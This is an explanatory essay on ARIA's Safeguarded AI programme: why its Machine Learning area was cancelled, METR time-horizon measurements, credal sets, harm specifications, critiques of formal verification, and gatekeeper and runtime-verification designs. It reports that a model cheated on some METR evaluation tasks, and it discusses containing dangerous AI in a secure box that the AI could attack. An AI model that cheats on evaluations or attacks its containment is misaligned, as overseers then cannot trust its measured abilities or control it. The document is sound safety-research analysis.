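An open checker can work with a secret prover because it can verify a proof regardless of what produced it. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple suggested that organisations that distrust each other could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. One organisation could then prove that its system met a specification while keeping the system private. He noted that this takes a lot of computation, though the amount needed is falling.

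By 2025 ARIA required the secret laboratory to be a UK non-profit with first-rate cybersecurity and a diverse board. Its only mission had to be ensuring that decisions about its technology served humanity. Companies and universities couldn't host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company could set up an affiliated non-profit, as long as the non-profit had its own board and legal structure. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. ARIA had relaxed one condition since 2024 by letting applicants propose their own rules on intellectual property.

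### How the Machine Learning area ended

ARIA spent more than a year looking for this organisation. *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), published in August, set out a plan to pay several groups for about four months to write full proposals, and then to choose one. ARIA opened the first phase on 2 April 2025, offering up to five teams enough money for one or two full-time people over three and a half months. The teams could discuss their ideas with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was the programme's scientific director. ARIA warned that it might "choose to fund zero teams" in the second phase if it wasn't confident enough in any of them.

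ARIA funded a handful of teams, and on 25 June it invited proposals from anyone for the £18m award, which was to cover 2026 and 2027. Proposals could run to 50 pages, with nine questions on the organisation, such as how it would choose and replace its board, and five on the research.

Two of the research questions look important in hindsight. ARIA asked applicants to choose a measure of progress for each of the four objectives and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. Applicants also had to predict how the scores would change over two years, both through their own work and through general improvements in AI. If an applicant expected general AI to improve fast enough, that prediction would have implied that the award wasn't needed.

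Dalrymple reached much the same conclusion before the 1 October deadline, in the conversation with ARIA's chief technology officer that led ARIA to end the area. In ARIA's interview he said he hadn't considered stopping "so close to applications closing" until that conversation. The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterwards. ARIA therefore probably made the decision in September, when the funded teams had already spent most of their time preparing for the award it then withdrew.

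His main reason was that many of the necessary abilities would arrive "soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He did not discuss how strong the teams were, so the interview doesn't settle whether the area could attract good enough people to the UK, a question he said in 2024 he was still trying to figure out.

ARIA moved the £18m to Scaffolding, soon renamed Tooling, and widened its scope. The tools had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted them to cover software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and less formal kinds of knowledge. In May 2026 Ammann reported that Tooling was fully funded. The programme still had money for Applications, where ARIA has since awarded £22m to eight projects in cybersecurity, its new focus. For these, Innovate UK Business Connect listed £2.5m to £3.5m for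 each team building secure software, and £2m to £3m for a team to attack what the others built.

The theory call, the backend and interface contracts, the first applications phase, the planning grants, the transferred £18m and the £22m come to about £64m, before counting the sociotechnical teams, but the programme's stated budget is still £59m. Some of the announced sums must overlap or have gone unspent, unless ARIA has raised the total without updating the published figure.

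The ownership rules are simpler now. Work in Tooling is open source or permissively licensed by default, and teams in Applications can keep some of their work private. No area has the general secrecy that Dalrymple planned for Machine Learning.

### The evidence from METR

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he pointed to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. He stressed that he was responding to the last four or five models, not to a single surprising one.

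METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes how METR paid people to attempt a set of tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and gave them up to eight hours. METR then took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. The models attempted the same tasks with no time limit. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

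The figures available shortly before the cancellation were a little higher. *tdko's Shortform* reported a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's earlier o3. At METR's 80% success threshold, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes.

tdko thought these numbers were disappointing. They fell well short of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of accelerating progress, and tdko took them as strong evidence against it. Dalrymple saw the same trend and decided that AI was moving faster than he had planned for. Both readings can be right, since each compares the data with a different prior expectation. But it does mean that Dalrymple's surprise is partly a fact about how cautious his expectations were when he designed the programme.

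Later results supported him. By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Even the enlarged set in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) contained few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

By June, METR could no longer reliably estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so the two higher figures are far beyond what the tasks can test. The lowest is still about five times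 GPT-5's figure from the year before.

The trend continued, but it covers software and research engineering. METR's tasks don't include describing a power grid correctly or training a controller that a checker can verify. In a forum discussion, *METR Time Horizons*, one participant also noted that the 50% and 80% horizons used to rise together but had recently diverged, and passed on a suggestion that noise had inflated the 50% figures.

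A model that fails half the time is good enough for some of the programme's work. If it has an even chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times, and the checker can easily discard the failed proofs. Where nothing can check the answer, a 50% success rate is close to useless, because nobody knows which answers are right. Whether answers can be checked is therefore a better guide than the time horizon to what ARIA could safely leave to general models.

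### What general models now cover

Finding safety proofs is the objective that general models cover best. Claude, which wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries, is a general model, not one trained for a programme like ARIA's. Cheating is also less of a worry here. Dalrymple pointed out that a small trusted checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests, since the AI must prove its claim for every case.

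The evidence is weaker for physical systems with neural-network controllers, which were the area's target, and for the looser guarantees that Dalrymple allowed in 2024. For those guarantees, a checker can confirm that a randomised calculation followed its rules, but this doesn't establish that it ran for long enough.

One of the two jobs in world-modelling is to extract parameters from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, and write them up in a formal language. In 2024 Dalrymple expected to need specially trained models for this, partly because the language would be new. The job now looks like ordinary work for a frontier model. As evidence of how much AI coding has improved, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. A model that can do that can probably learn a new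 modelling language from its manual. Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train future models on the programme's open tools.

The other job is getting the description right. The bioinformatics model's work could be compared with an existing program, but nobody has a correct model of the island's cables and forecast errors. People would have had to audit such descriptions even if the organisation had not been cancelled, though it was supposed to work on making them easy to audit and consistent with current science.

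Coherent reasoning is harder to judge. The chance that the turbine fails and the cable snaps on the same night can't be higher than the chance that the turbine fails, but a language model asked for the two probabilities separately can break this rule. Dalrymple aimed to build the consistency in, for example by training a network to approximate the probabilities that a particular world model implies. He contrasted this with systems trained end to end without such a constraint, which is roughly how companies train general models. A capable model might write a program that calculates the probabilities correctly, but longer time horizons on software tasks don't show that it can do so efficiently for a large world model.

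Policy training seems the least likely to arrive by default. A general model is a poor choice for adjusting a battery every second. The island needs a small, fast network trained for the job, together with a backup policy that has stronger guarantees. AI agents can write the training code, and will no doubt get better at it. But the objective was a general method for producing policies that perform well and can be verified, and AI companies have less reason of their own to develop one.

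This leaves a gap in the programme's argument. Machine Learning was supposed to show that provably safe systems can compete with ordinary ones, and neither of the two remaining areas has that task. The cybersecurity projects may show that verified software is worth having, but they can't show whether a verified grid controller wastes more of the battery than an unverified one.

Dalrymple had planned a single award to one institution, so he had merged the work into four interdependent objectives. When general models made some of them less valuable, ARIA had to decide whether to fund all four or none. A smaller grant for policy training alone would have needed a new competition, with two years of the programme left.

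### What ARIA gave up with the institution

ARIA had planned a physically and digitally secure place to use dangerous AI. In its 2025 calls, ARIA described a highly advanced system, unsafe to release, that people could keep in a secure box, where it would produce narrower systems and proofs about them. A proof checker replaces only part of that security. It stops the AI from passing off a false proof, but not from attacking the computer it runs on while it is supposed to be looking for a proof.

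With no secure institution, the programme depends more on how the companies' own models behave. Ammann acknowledges this in her list of open questions. She writes that how useful AI can be in formal verification depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are, and she asks whether to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

The case for secrecy had also weakened. When ARIA explained the rest of its change of direction in early 2026, it said that progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If others can obtain equally dangerous capabilities, one British laboratory prevents little harm by keeping its own secret.

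This is a good argument against paying for secrecy, but the danger remains. If a method for building systems that reliably satisfy any specification would help people who intend harm, it will do so whoever develops it. The most likely developers are now the frontier companies, which will decide for themselves what to publish. ARIA would have required its own organisation to have a board with the public interest as its sole mission and a process for reviewing each release. Dalrymple hopes the companies will train their models on the open toolkit, which makes the problem more pressing because the training would improve the same abilities he once wanted to keep secret.

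ARIA also lost the chance to try out an unusual kind of AI organisation. It had asked applicants how to make non-profit status as hard as possible to reverse, how to keep inventions from passing to a spin-off or an exclusive licensee, and how to buy enough computing power without handing control to the supplier. Some of the funded teams may have had good answers, and ARIA allowed them to publish what they had written, but no organisation will now test those answers under pressure.

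The most practical loss is that the tools no longer have their intended main customer and maintainer. Under the 2025 timetable, the Machine Learning organisation was to approve the requirements for the backend and the interface in May 2026, then take over the finished code in August or September 2027 and maintain it. The programme is due to end a few months after that. Ammann says the programme is still trying to figure out how to maintain, document and govern the toolkit.

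## World models and safety specifications

People still have to get the world model and the safety specification right, however good the proofs are. In 2022 Dalrymple was very ambitious about both. Since then the programme has moved towards smaller models and more modest specifications, and has spent much of its theory funding on the language for writing them.

### From one model to a language for many

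In 2022, Dalrymple wanted a single model that worked at several scales. A commenter who restated the plan gave the example of a well-known AI safety test case, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical cell for cell, on a plate without causing any other large effects. The model for that task would range from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates.

By 2024 Dalrymple was asking for many smaller models, each for a single application and all written in one shared language. He then had to decide what that language should be able to express.

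An *ontology* is a list of the kinds of things that exist and the ways they can be related. The island's might include turbines, batteries and cables, and a rule that a cable joins two places. If programmers built that list into the language, the islanders couldn't use it to describe a heat pump when somebody installed one. Dalrymple took this warning from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. The essay argues that the contents of the world are too complex for people to build into a program by hand, and that programmers should build in only general methods for finding and representing them.

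Dalrymple therefore asked for a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can write whatever ontology they need. Differential equations are one example, because they describe how quantities change but leave open which quantities there are.

His framework had to be much broader than that. He hoped to unify languages including differential equations, processes that jump between states at random, Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving from place to place), and even large language models, treated as programs that make random choices. He also dropped the common restriction to a finite number of states, because a quantity like the island's frequency deviation can take any value. He asked only that a countable series of bounded pieces cover all the states, such as −1 to 1, then −2 to 2, and so on. A proof can then deal with one piece at a time.

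Ammann kept the meta-ontology in 2026. She is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things connect and combine. It can represent electronic circuits, Petri nets and the internal structure of programs as diagrams, which is why she thinks one system could hold them all. She compares the most ambitious version of the project to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to SQL, the standard language for databases. Codd's model isn't specific to any field, so banks and hospitals can both keep their records in it.

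She also suggests that in climate science or macroeconomics, where the causes are uncertain, the goal may have to shift from checking that a model is correct to checking that it is consistent. A consistent model can still be wrong, so people would learn less about the world from a proof based on one than Dalrymple originally hoped.

### Credal sets

The island's model limits the forecast error but doesn't give the probability of any particular error. Often people also have a rough idea of the probabilities. A *credal set* represents this knowledge as a set of probability distributions, all plausible and none preferred. The set is convex, which means that any mixture of two distributions in it is also in it.

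*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are green or blue in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of drawing green could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Economists call the uncertainty about green Knightian.

Now suppose the islanders' records show that demand spikes on between 10% and 20% of evenings, and that a spike causes a fault between 1% and 5% of the time. Nobody can narrow these ranges further. Multiplying the ends of the ranges gives four extreme cases:

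| Chance of a spike | Chance of a fault, given a spike | Chance of a fault through a spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Every other combination falls between 0.001 and 0.01. If the specification limits the chance of such a fault to 0.02, the grid meets it for every distribution in the set. If the limit is 0.005, the grid fails to meet it for at least one distribution, because the last row gives 0.01. Some of the distributions meet the stricter limit, but the islanders don't know whether the true distribution is one of them.

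An engineer who used the middle of each range would have calculated 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.0045 and approved the grid under the stricter limit. The credal set prevents this mistake. The islanders can also use it to decide what to measure next. If they could establish that a spike causes a fault at most 2.5% of the time, the highest possible chance would fall to 0.005 and the grid would just meet the limit.

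To do this for a long chain of events, a program needs a rule for combining credal sets. Programmers call such a rule a *monad*. It computes the combined uncertainty of one step and a second step that depends on the first step's result. The *convex-powerset-of-distributions monad* is the standard rule when each step produces a convex set of distributions. Dalrymple described it in 2022 as the natural way to combine Knightian uncertainty with ordinary probability, and in 2024 he named it as one possible basis for the modelling language.

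His plan needed both worst-case and probabilistic uncertainty. If the model treated the motion of every air molecule as a worst case, it would have to allow for all the air in a room rushing into one corner, and no policy could pass. If it gave everything an exact probability, an AI searching for a plan could exploit errors in those probabilities. One commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in finding uncertainty sets wide enough to expose a dangerous policy but narrow enough to let a useful one through.

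Under the standard rule, the order of the steps can also change the answer. Suppose a switch sends the island's power through either the north cable or the south cable, and nobody knows which. A storm then hits one of the cables, chosen by a fair coin. If the program handles the switch first, the storm hits the live cable with a probability of exactly 1/2, whichever way the switch is set. If the program handles the storm first, the rule lets the switch's position depend on where the storm struck, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

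Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving every unknown a name. Unknowns with the same name must have the same value, while those with different names can vary separately. Using a single name for the switch therefore gives 1/2 in either order. Their software will not combine two parts of a model that accidentally use the same name until someone renames one.

The choice of names is still an assumption about the island. One name is right if a technician sets the switch in the morning and leaves it alone. If an intruder can move the switch after seeing the storm, the model needs two names, and using one would seriously underestimate the danger.

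### Storage for many agents

Formal descriptions get long, and people are bad at reading them. In 2022 Dalrymple answered this worry by pointing to Google's several billion lines of code. By his account, at least three people had reviewed each line. His version-control system for world models relied on the same kind of line-by-line human review.

That habit depends on people being able to keep up. Ammann's 2026 thesis starts from a situation where they can't, because AI agents write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. She therefore wants the storage system to do much more of the checking.

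Ordinary version control compares text. Suppose one agent raises the limit on the island's forecast errors from 10 to 15 kilowatts after new measurements. Another agent, working on a copy that still has the old limit, adds the certificate that the frequency stays within 0.2 hertz. The two edits are in different files, so a text-based system would merge them without reporting a conflict. But the certificate would then be false, because under the new limit a deviation of 0.2 hertz could grow to 0.25.

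In Ammann's design, the system would store models, programs and proofs as structured objects whose connections it can follow. It would refuse a merge that violated a constraint and report which constraint had failed. After a change, it would recheck only the affected parts, so that one edit to a large model didn't delay every other agent. The system would keep both failed and successful attempts. The checker would run close to the AI model, possibly on the same machines, so that an agent quickly learned whether a step had worked.

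These were still goals in May 2026. Ammann calls them "high-level desiderata" and argues that they are realistic because database engineers, compiler writers and the makers of proof assistants have each solved part of the problem. The system would catch only conflicts between its own entries, so if 15 kilowatts is too low, every agent could still agree on it and every proof could still pass.

### What must not happen

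The 2022 specification was to be a list of features whose scores had to stay near zero. Dalrymple was optimistic about finding suitable features because of work on *boundaries* by the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant.

A cell or a person has an inside and an outside, which affect each other through a boundary such as a membrane or the skin and senses. The mathematical version of this boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of quantities that separates the inside from the outside. Once you know those quantities, learning more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. An AI could then have a rule against breaking through the boundaries of people or other living systems. This approach is attractive because the same idea might apply to cells, people and whole societies, without anyone having to write down all of human values.

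Dalrymple expected boundaries to rule out deaths from violence and pandemics. They would not cover cancer, which develops inside the boundary, and an AI would have to cross the boundary to treat it. They also handle neglect poorly. An AI that cut off power to the island's hospital would kill patients on ventilators without crossing the boundary of their skin. Dalrymple separately wanted to require a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living, which would protect the hospital.

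Another weakness of scores near zero is that no policy can pass if an epidemic is going to reach the island anyway, because the scores will be bad whatever the AI does. Dalrymple dealt with this in a 2022 footnote. While the AI was building its planet-scale infrastructure, the system would score only the difference its own actions made.

In 2024 the footnote's idea became his main example of a specification:

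E_ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

S is the place in the model where a controller goes, ω is everything the controller doesn't decide, such as the weather, and v is a person. The formula compares two runs of the model with the same ω, one with the AI in charge and one with the AI doing nothing. E averages over ω to give the probability that at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. This probability must be below 1 in 10,000.

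An AI can always meet this specification by doing nothing, because it then harms no one who would otherwise have been safe. The specification also doesn't require the AI to prevent harms that would have happened anyway, so the epidemic no longer makes every policy fail.

Suppose that "doing nothing" means leaving the island's old controller in place, and that the old controller's blackouts harm somebody on 300 evenings in a million, while the AI's blackouts harm somebody on 120. On 80 of those 120 evenings, the AI harms only people whom the old controller would also have harmed. That leaves 40 evenings in a million with a new victim, a probability of 0.00004, so the AI passes. If all 120 evenings had produced new victims, the probability would be 0.00012. The AI would then fail, even though it harms people on fewer than half as many evenings as the old controller, because people saved do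 not offset new victims in the formula.

It also counts one victim the same as a thousand, and a broken arm the same as a death if both count as "harmed". An AI that lets a blackout happen when it could easily have prevented it still passes, as long as the old controller would have let it happen too.

If "nothing" meant leaving the battery idle, a steady forecast error of 10 kilowatts would push the frequency past its limit in six seconds. Almost everyone would then lose power regularly in the second run, so almost none of the harm the AI caused would count. A careless engineer could satisfy the specification by choosing a very bad baseline.

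In the August 2024 revision, Dalrymple pointed to work by Joseph Halpern and colleagues on measuring harm, and to a decision rule by Halpern and Samantha Leung based on regret. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out, on average, than the best available action. Their rule gives each probability distribution in a set a weight and picks the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Standing by during a preventable blackout would have a high regret. But people would first have to assign a numerical value to every outcome, which the harm formula does not require.

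In 2026, Ammann still uses the comparison with doing nothing as her example. She also includes statements in temporal logic, which can express order and deadlines. One such statement is that, with a probability of at least 0.999, the hospital's power returns within ten seconds of any blackout. Boundaries play no part in her description of specifications or in Dalrymple's 2024 description.

### The map and the territory

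*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described the general approach behind the programme and named it "guaranteed safe AI". The approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof can only be about symbols, so even a good proof covers a simplified description of the world and not the world itself, which is what people care about.

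Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. The proof did not cover the descent, or even a short circuit in the computer running the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software proofs would leave about 80% of it in place. He adds that companies have spent millions on the safety of self-driving cars, yet no car has a proof that it won't crash.

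In 2022 Dalrymple wrote that he used to make the same objection, that the map is not the territory, to similar proposals by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He had since come to believe that people could make good enough maps, though probably only with credal sets or something like them.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gave the fullest reply. She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model needs to be accurate, not exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 45. She calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*. It allows everything that can happen, along with some things that can't, so anything true of every outcome in the model is also true of what actually happens.

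Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replied that it would be enough to check whether any protein in the virus could pair with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people. Because this test overapproximates the harmful cases, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

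This is a good answer for viruses that have to enter cells on their own. It doesn't cover Dickson's other case, where someone inserts harmful DNA directly into a cell, and it assumes that scientists can reliably predict how two proteins will interact. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that Ammann was also answering, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

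Even where the science is well understood, people have to choose how cautious the model should be. The island's limit of 10 kilowatts might be too low, so a proof that relies on it may not apply to the real island. The engineers could raise the limit to 60 to be safe, but an error of 60 kilowatts in either direction can move the frequency 0.6 hertz above or below the controller's target. The specification allows only 0.5, so no controller could be proved to meet it.

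A commenter under Ammann's reply thought this problem was hopeless in general and called the idea of useful sound overapproximations "risible". The commenter liked Ammann's plan to monitor a running system for signs that the model is wrong, but saw no point in it if there were really a guarantee. This second criticism is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions hold, and it makes sense to monitor them.

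Dickson also wrote that supporters of the approach want failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification can instead limit the probability of harm, as Dalrymple's formula does. This corrects Dickson's description of the goal, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 is still a claim about the world model.

Another commenter asked Ammann how anybody would overapproximate human psychology. She had largely conceded the point in her post. She wrote that the approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people decide to do.

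With that restriction, her reply is a reasonable defence of the single-application models of 2024 and 2026. It is a much weaker defence of the 2022 plan, because a model good enough to end the acute risk period would have to cover the behaviour of governments and rival AI developers, and often of a few individuals within them.

Dickson also worried that a buyer can't tell whether their machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular system, together with hardware that people can trust hasn't been tampered with. That would show that the proof applies to the machine, but people would still have to check the model of the machine's environment.

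### What the theory projects have produced

A reviewer of the 2023 explanation also criticised the lack of prototypes, saying that most of the technical work had gone into mathematical foundations. The reviewer expected minimal prototypes built to test the doubtful steps to fail, and thought this was a good reason to build them soon. One of the explanation's co-authors gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers.

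The programme funded theory first. At its first workshop, in December 2023, participants drew up questions for the theory teams. Researchers on ARIA's list of projects have since made clear progress on two of those questions.

One question was whether "variable names" could stop the order of steps from mattering when a program combines chance with unknowns. Liell-Cock and Staton have shown that they can, and built a working tool. In one of their examples, a robot has to make two successful moves to reach its goal, and each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The tool calculates that the robot reaches the goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

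The exact method checks every combination of extreme values. Each new unknown doubles the number of combinations, so thirty unknowns would give more than a billion. The tool therefore offers two shortcuts. One searches for the worst case by moving step by step towards worse results, which is fast but doesn't by itself prove that nothing worse exists. The other carries ranges through the calculation in a single pass. The resulting range always contains the true one, but it can be much too wide. For the island's switch and storm it would return 0 to 1, because the method doesn't account for both halves of the calculation concerning the same switch.

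The tool also handles only a finite number of outcomes, while the programme aims to model continuous quantities like frequency. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) presents a simpler language of the same kind, in which programs are translated into diagrams. People can prove facts about the programs by redrawing the diagrams according to fixed rules, and Ammann hopes to use this sort of reasoning across many modelling languages.

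The workshop's other question was whether a safety proof for a whole system could be built from proofs for its parts. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) gives a general method. Each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its own behaviour. If each part's assumption follows from the guarantees of the parts connected to it, the whole system is safe.

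Suppose a cable joins the island to a neighbour with the same controller, and that every second a tenth of each island's deviation spills over to the other. Each island's engineers assume that the neighbour is within 0.25 hertz of its target now. If their own island is also within 0.25 hertz, its deviation a second later is at most 0.125 carried over from its own present deviation, 0.1 from forecast errors and 0.025 from the neighbour, which adds up to the guaranteed limit of 0.25. Each guarantee about the next second uses only assumptions about the present one, so the argument isn't circular even though each island relies on the other. If both islands start within 0.25 hertz, they stay there. Neither team has to inspect the other's controller.

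Capucci and Myers extend this to systems described by differential equations, which covers many physical machines. They leave practical software for later work.

These are real results, and the robot is a small example of the kind critics had asked for, but it involves no AI and no choice of policy. The commenter who brought up strawberries wanted a toy problem in which the only policies that pass the proof behave more mildly than an ordinary optimiser would, and that example is still missing.

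In May 2026, Ammann still described the single definition of the programme's languages as a goal. ARIA now lists several of the theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's and one at the University of Edinburgh on the "core representation" behind the programme.

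## The gatekeeper: checking what an AI system proposes to do

Once the islanders have a world model and a safety specification, they have to decide what to check against them, and when. In 2022 Dalrymple planned one very large check before release, in which a verified program would examine the whole top-level policy. If the stakeholders approved the policy, it might then run for decades. In his 2024 thesis he planned a separate safeguard for each task, called a gatekeeper, and allowed some of the checking to happen while the system was running.

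"Gatekeeper" has two meanings in that thesis. In the summary, Dalrymple describes an AI, built for one application, that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. TNW's launch report, *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), called this a "digital sentinel". In the detailed description, the gatekeeper is a production process that ends when a checker accepts a proof and people release the finished system. The two meanings are compatible if the finished system contains its own guard, which was one of the options.

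Dalrymple told TNW that focusing heavily on formal logic carried the risk of having to build AI abilities from scratch. He wanted to use a frontier model as the engine and have it run "along rails of mathematical reasoning".

### How to build one

Suppose the islanders want an AI to decide when their electric ferries may charge. A single cable supplies the harbour, and it fails if the load gets too high.

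The work starts with several copies of a frontier model, each with extra training for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with the islanders and turns their conclusions into proposed changes to the specification. Another talks to the engineers, and others read scientific papers and measurements. If a meter reports a negative load for an hour, one of them can suggest a plausible correction. None of them can change the world model directly, because people audit every proposed change first.

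Dalrymple limited the modelling copies to roughly human ability, which makes sense because people have to catch the copies' mistakes by reading their work. In his diagram, the parts whose output a checker tests can be "potentially strongly superhuman".

The modelling stage produces a precise claim to prove, which is that for every plausible starting situation, the chance of an unsafe run is at most some fixed percentage. The claim has to hold for every such situation because the islanders can't assign probabilities to some things, such as how many ferries are in the harbour. The percentage limits the risk from the uncertainties they can assign probabilities to.

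Another copy of the frontier model then searches for a proof. Dalrymple wanted a single language that could express many kinds of certificate, so that the AI could combine them in any valid argument. He expected the more logical certificates to divide an endless range of situations into a finite number of bounded pieces, leaving one numerical claim to prove about each piece.

The AI also has to reason consistently about probabilities while it searches, which was the purpose of the coherent-reasoning objective. Dalrymple suggested using neural networks for this, either to guide an exact algorithm or to approximate the answers directly. Bad guesses only slow the exact algorithm down, whereas direct approximation is fast but can give wrong answers.

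Meanwhile, a version of reinforcement learning turns another copy into the ferry controller. The training rewards the controller both for doing its job and for being easy to verify. Training may also shrink the network, for example by removing connections or training a smaller network to imitate it. If the proof search fails, training continues. Once the checker accepts a proof, the islanders can switch the controller on.

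They also need a backup policy. The main policy should perform well in ordinary conditions, while the backup sacrifices performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of conditions. On the island, the backup might stop any more ferries from starting to charge.

### A certificate for a small probability

The certificate for the island's frequency, 0.2 hertz, ruled out a bad outcome completely. Many safety specifications only limit the probability of a bad outcome, so they need a different kind of certificate.

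The cable's load is measured in units above its normal level, so it can be negative. The cable overloads at 10. Under the backup policy, the load rises by one unit each minute with a probability of at most 0.25, and otherwise falls by one. The islanders accept at most a 1% chance of an overload.

The certificate is the formula V(x) = (1/3)^(10−x), where x is the load. It equals 1 at the overload point, x = 10, and falls by a factor of three for each unit below that. With the backup in charge, the chance of ever reaching overload from a load of x is at most V(x).

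| Load that an action leaves | Limit on the chance of ever overloading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/729, or 0.14% | Allow |
| 5 | 1/243, or 0.41% | Allow |
| 6 | 1/81, or 1.23% | Refuse; the backup acts |
| 7 | 1/27, or 3.7% | Refuse; the backup acts |

To see why the limit holds, let p be the probability that the load goes up. A step up triples V, and a step down divides it by three. The average value of V a minute later is therefore

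p × 3V + (1 − p) × V/3.

If p is 0.25, this comes to 0.75V + 0.25V = V. If p is smaller, the tripled value counts for less and the average is lower. With p = 0.1, it is 0.3V + 0.3V = 0.6V. So V never rises on average as long as p stays at or below 0.25, even if p changes from minute to minute or somebody hostile chooses it.

If the load starts at 4, V starts at 1/729. We stop the clock in any run where the cable overloads, so V stays at 1 in those runs, and it is above zero in all the others. The average of V is therefore at least the fraction of runs that have overloaded. Since that average starts at 1/729 and can't rise, at most 1 run in 729 overloads. This is true for any number of minutes, so the limit covers the whole future.

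Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes "reach-avoid supermartingales", which also deal with whether a system reaches its goal. Ammann's 2026 thesis includes them among the learned certificates, where a neural network replaces the formula for V. The checker must then confirm that the network's value is never negative, is at least 1 wherever there is an overload, and never rises on average from any other state. Confirming this for every state is much harder for a network than for a formula with one variable.

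### Checking every action

The islanders could prove before release that the ferry controller never makes a dangerous decision, but the proof would have to cover the whole network in every situation it might encounter. *Runtime verification* avoids this by checking each decision just before it takes effect.

Dalrymple describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a verifier checks that the backup policy would very probably still be able to return the system to safety afterwards. The main policy can be of any complexity, because the check doesn't depend on how that policy chose the action.

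Suppose the controller proposes to let two ferries charge, which would leave the load at 4. The backup policy could take over from there with at most a 0.14% chance of an overload, so the verifier allows the action. Later the controller proposes an action that would leave the load at 7. From there, the chance of an overload under the backup could be as high as 3.7%, so the verifier rejects the action and the backup acts instead. The verifier had already established, before allowing the previous action a minute earlier, that the backup could take over safely. The backup also acts if the verifier runs out of time.

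Dalrymple thought runtime verification would be especially useful where checking all possible cases in advance would take exponential amounts of computation, because the verifier has to check only the current situation.

He also noted that an inductive proof can certify such a system, since each safe step leads to another. This works when each step is certain to be safe, but small probabilities of failure add up. Suppose the controller repeatedly raises the load from 4 to 5 and then leaves the backup to bring it down again. The verifier allows the action each time because 0.41% is below 1%. But if the true chance of a step up is 0.25, each cycle has a 0.27% chance of ending in an overload, and the probability that the cable has overloaded after a thousand cycles is about 94%.

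The same certificate can fix this if the islanders treat their 1% as a budget for a fixed period. Raising the load from 4 to 5 increases V by 2/729, or 0.27%. Starting the evening at a load of 4 already uses 0.14%, so three such increases bring the total to 0.96%. The verifier would have to refuse a fourth because it would exceed the budget. Raising the load from 1 to 2 uses only 1/27 as much of the budget, so a good controller would learn to work at low loads.

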